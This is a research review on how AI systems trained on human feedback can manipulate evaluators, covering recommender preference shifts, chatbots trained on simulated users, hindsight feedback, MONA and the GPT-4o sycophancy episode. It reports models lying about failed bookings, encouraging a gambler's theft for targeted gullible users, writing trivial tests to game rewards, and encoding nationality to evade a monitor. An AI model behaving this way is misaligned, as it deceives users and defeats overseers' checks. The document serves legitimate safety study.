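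Tzeng and Dignum also point out that people often depart from their values for a while without giving them up. An employee who values honesty may keep something from a client during a negotiation because her manager asks her to. A system that took this for a change of values would start serving values she doesn't hold. In the framework of Carroll and colleagues, it would have assigned her the wrong cognitive state θ, and would therefore misjudge every objective that depends on her current θ.

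Tzeng and Dignum recommend negotiation for conflicts between people. In their example, planners, developers and residents argue over a city's land use and revise the plan together. A person's earlier and later selves can't negotiate like this. The woman can only leave instructions for the companion at twenty-five and overrule them at thirty-five.

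## What happens when systems are trained on evaluations given at different times

Researchers have trained recommender systems and chatbots on evaluations that people, or programs imitating people, gave at different times. Most of these experiments measure changes in how someone judges a single answer, which are smaller than the change in the woman's tastes between twenty-five and thirty-five. Suppose the companion tells her that a flat is quiet, and she thanks it, but the flat turns out to be above a bar. She still wants a quiet flat, so she will change her evaluation of the answer once she hears the noise. If the companion had made her enjoy noise, she would have no reason to change it.

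Hibbard's dilemma concerns systems that can change their evaluators' values. An experiment bears on it directly if the system can change the evaluators' preferences. If the evaluators only misjudge particular answers, the experiment bears on it by analogy. It can show how readily a system learns to exploit its evaluators, but not how it would treat people whose values it could permanently change.

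### Ratings during use

The most direct evidence comes from simulated recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who pick one item at each step from a list the recommender offers, and whose preferences shift with what they are shown. Preferences and items are both lists of numbers, and an item's value to the user, written *x* · *u*, is the sum of the products of matching entries. The recommender is optimized for high engagement, so at each step the user evaluates it with the preferences she has at that step. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so the recommender can increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

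A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A myopic recommender, which served only their present preferences, did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers also gave users random recommendations to estimate how their preferences would have changed on their own. With these recommendations, the preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

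Carroll and colleagues needed a number for how far a recommender had moved people, and used

sum over *t* of E(*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *w*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the item the user chose at step *t*, *u*ₜ is her preferences at that step, and *w*ₜ is a set of preferences that the designers regard as safe. Suppose a jazz video is worth 0.9 to the woman as she is now and would be worth 0.5 by the safe preferences. That video adds 0.4 to the sum.

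If *w*ₜ is the preferences she started with, the sum works much like Hibbard's δ, because it compares her later and earlier ratings of the same outcomes. Carroll and colleagues call this choice very crude, since people change anyway. They also use the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, which adds the baseline that Hibbard's filter lacks. The formula still misses one of the cases that the filter misses, because the sum goes down if a recommender makes her less fond of the things she chooses.

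By this kind of measure, the long-run recommender did 35 per cent worse than the myopic one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender that the researchers had trained with a penalty for such shifts. The second gap isn't surprising, because the penalised recommender was trained on the measure. The first gap is more informative. It supports the view that a system that optimises over a longer period has more to gain from changing people. However, the myopic recommender also changed people, so a short horizon didn't prevent the problem.

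The researchers also trained a model on records of past choices to predict how users' preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. It predicted these changes almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. This is encouraging for Hibbard, whose agent has to predict the same thing, but the researchers gave the model the rule for how preferences lead to choices, and nobody knows that rule exactly for real people. They also chose the rule for how the simulated users changed, taking it from earlier work. The experiment therefore shows what a recommender will do if people's preferences are that easy to change, but it doesn't test whether they are.

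### When only a few users can be influenced

Two years later, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win the approval of simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers retrained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and to avoid replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the whole process several times.

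In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or drinking, and rate it highly if it encourages them. The chatbot had been through safety training and at first gave sensible advice, but after a few rounds of retraining it encouraged them. It told a pharmacist who gambled that her plan to sell medicine from work was clever, and explained how to hide it.

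Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for such encouragement, so the researchers gave most of the users better judgement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged the users who rewarded it and treated the rest properly.

The word "gullible" might have made the groups too easy to tell apart, so another test distinguished them only by their favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red and to give sound advice to those who liked blue. In a third test, nothing in the opening messages distinguished the groups, so the chatbot had to find out by talking to them, and it made more mistakes. Its conversations were harmful 75 per cent of the time with users who rewarded encouragement and 20 per cent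 of the time with the others.

Harm to so few people is hard to see in an average. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent of such users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Hibbard's agent also uses averages. If the companion made 2 per cent of the population rate everything 0.5 higher, the average rating would rise by only 0.01. In principle his filter would detect the rise, but errors in the simulated ratings could easily be larger.

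Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into the process, which helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and talked more users out of their trips, a tactic the second model was worse at spotting. Soares and colleagues had predicted this kind of result for penalties on manipulation.

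The researchers call all this feedback gaming. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering", which they think fits deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's values. In their view, the chatbot mostly exploited faults in how users rated it rather than changing the users' own standards. The experiment therefore bears on Hibbard's dilemma by analogy, showing that a training process can find the few evaluators worth influencing without being designed to.

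The researchers didn't test real users, and they admit that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where one might expect slower and subtler manipulation. Harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable at that length, so this result is better evidence about the training method than about the incentive to manipulate.

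### Ratings after the consequences

A user who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Waiting for the real consequences would help, but it would be slow and sometimes cruel. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), instead had a language model simulate the consequences and showed them to the evaluator before the evaluator rated the advice.

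In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose between three products. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot could see all the products' features. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either straight after the purchase decision or after learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

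They measured the customer's true utility separately. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays 500 dollars when the cheapest suitable television costs 400 scores 0.8.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way assured a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose, and the chatbot trained on it said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

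Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who saw a list of products, asked about their features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Half used one chatbot and half used the other. They rated their chatbot from 1 to 5, and again at the end, after buyers had found out whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

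| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The difference in the later ratings is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the people who gave these ratings didn't supply the feedback used in training, and the researchers had told them what to want, so a participant told to want 8K resolution could hardly come to prefer something else.

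Preferences are fixed in the theory too. Let *s* be the state of the world after the conversation, *z* the person's state of mind, θ their preferences, and *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) the utility they can expect from there. Immediate feedback and hindsight feedback then estimate

average of *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) over the states *s* that the person believes in

average of *EU*(*s*, *z*; θ) over the states *s* that the simulation produces

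The chatbot can change what the person believes, so it can raise the first average without helping anyone. The second average comes from a simulation that doesn't take the conversation as evidence about the products, so the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing a television, even if the simulation is inaccurate. The preferences θ are the same in both lines, and the argument doesn't allow for conversations that change them.

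Hindsight therefore corrects mistaken judgements but would do little about altered values. In Hibbard's terms, it uses a later outcome, but the evaluator is still the person after the conversation. If the companion has made the woman enjoy noise, she will look back on her first year above the bar and rate the advice highly. Hibbard's moving date combines a later outcome with an earlier judge, the woman as she was before the companion recommended the flat. Liang and colleagues' results are good evidence for using the later outcome.

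### Approval before the consequences

Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued for the opposite order, in which the evaluator approves or rejects each action before anything comes of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were worried about plans that take several steps, where an early step makes a later evaluation unreliable. The name abbreviates "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

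reward now + discounted sum of all later rewards

and their agent chooses the action that maximises

reward now + approval now

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like. The agent gets no credit for what later happens, so it has no reason to follow a plan that the overseer wouldn't have predicted to be good.

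In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. It received high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent received the same rewards for each step, but its test-writing got no credit for the program that followed. It received less reward in total but wrote better programs.

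In another experiment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through the tone of the rewritten version, making the same finances sound more worrying for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this agent's decisions changed. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its performance didn't depend on nationality.

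Farquhar and colleagues also tested timing directly. They passed the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and rewarded the summary according to the resulting decision, instead of asking an overseer whether it looked useful. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but its approval now depended on an outcome. It went back to hiding the nationality in the summary, this time for the fixed model to detect.

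The same problem could affect Hibbard's self-modeling agent, which also looks only one action ahead and scores actions by what happened afterwards. People as they were before an action would still give low ratings to a life they disliked. But if the companion could make the outcomes look better to them than they were, it would have an incentive to do so even when choosing one action at a time.

MONA removes one incentive to alter people, because the agent gets no credit for later ratings. In the help-or-alter example, the agent compares 0.6 for helping with 0.3 for altering, so it helps, as long as the overseer doesn't approve of the alteration. But once someone has changed, the changed person gives the approval, as with Hibbard's moving date. None of the experiments tests this, because their evaluators were language models or simple rules whose standards stayed the same.

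Farquhar and colleagues say their method does nothing about undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. They prove that the agent has no incentive to control its later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present approval, for example by making a bad action sound promising. The dishonest shopping assistant does this, and showing the overseer the consequences would help. But Farquhar and colleagues expect evaluating in hindsight to be more dangerous for very capable systems, because it rewards plans that people don't understand. They would rather deal with flattery in other ways.

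The two groups worry about different failures, and a companion could have both. It could lie to the woman about a flat this afternoon, or spend a year preparing her to approve of the flat. Showing her the consequences before she gives her evaluation is a good remedy for the lie, but it may do more harm than good if the companion has spent a year preparing her.

Requiring approval in advance also means that an agent will miss good ideas its overseers can't follow, because it can do only what they expect to work. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They don't recommend the method for current systems, for which they think closer monitoring is enough.

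### What happened to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

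Before the release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and finished the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The trial with users couldn't have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal: people's reactions while using the model. The trial also gave the company a second way to reward flattery. Krueger and colleagues had found that selecting between systems can bring back an incentive that was left out of each system's training, and in this case both the training and the selection favoured flattery.

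OpenAI had already given a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) quoted part of this explanation on his blog.

The episode fits the experiments with simulated users, but it shows little more than that. OpenAI was describing its own mistake a week after the release, and called its conclusions an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The company gave no figures for the flattery or for the users' preferences, and didn't report whether anybody's values had changed. A few days would hardly have been long enough to show such a change.

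### How people rated conversations that might disempower them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and has more data but no training experiment. It looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or with actions that don't fit their values. For example, a user might ask Claude whether her partner is a bad person and accept the verdict, or send messages Claude wrote for her without changing them.

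The researchers had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. When they included moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the topics people would most often discuss with a companion.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

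The researchers then looked at conversations with signs of actual harm. When the user had visibly come to believe something false, the share of thumbs-up was again above average. When the user had acted against her values or made a judgement that wasn't her own, the share was well below average. These signs often included regret, such as people saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent.

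This difference is the study's closest parallel to Hibbard's problem. People who could still see the harm by their old standards complained, while people whose view of the world had changed were pleased. A company that trained its model on these ratings would discourage the first kind of harm and encourage the second. But the second group had changed their beliefs about facts, such as whether their neighbours were spying on them, and better information might in principle reverse that change. The study has no record of what users valued before they talked to Claude, so it can't show that the conversations changed their values.

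It also doesn't show that people liked these conversations because of the risk. People who ask for personal advice may tend to be grateful, although the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area they checked. People who rate conversations may also be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifications are also rough. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's classification, but there are only four levels, and "mild" and "moderate" are one level apart.

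Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. This could mean that people were becoming more willing to hand decisions to Claude, which would be a lasting change. It could also mean that different people were leaving ratings, or that the same people had become more open about their troubles. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow people over time.

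AI companies often train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. They don't usually train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose among the answers. Giving it more answers to choose from didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model did not reliably steer Claude away from such replies. Because the requests were chosen to provoke them, the result doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary use.
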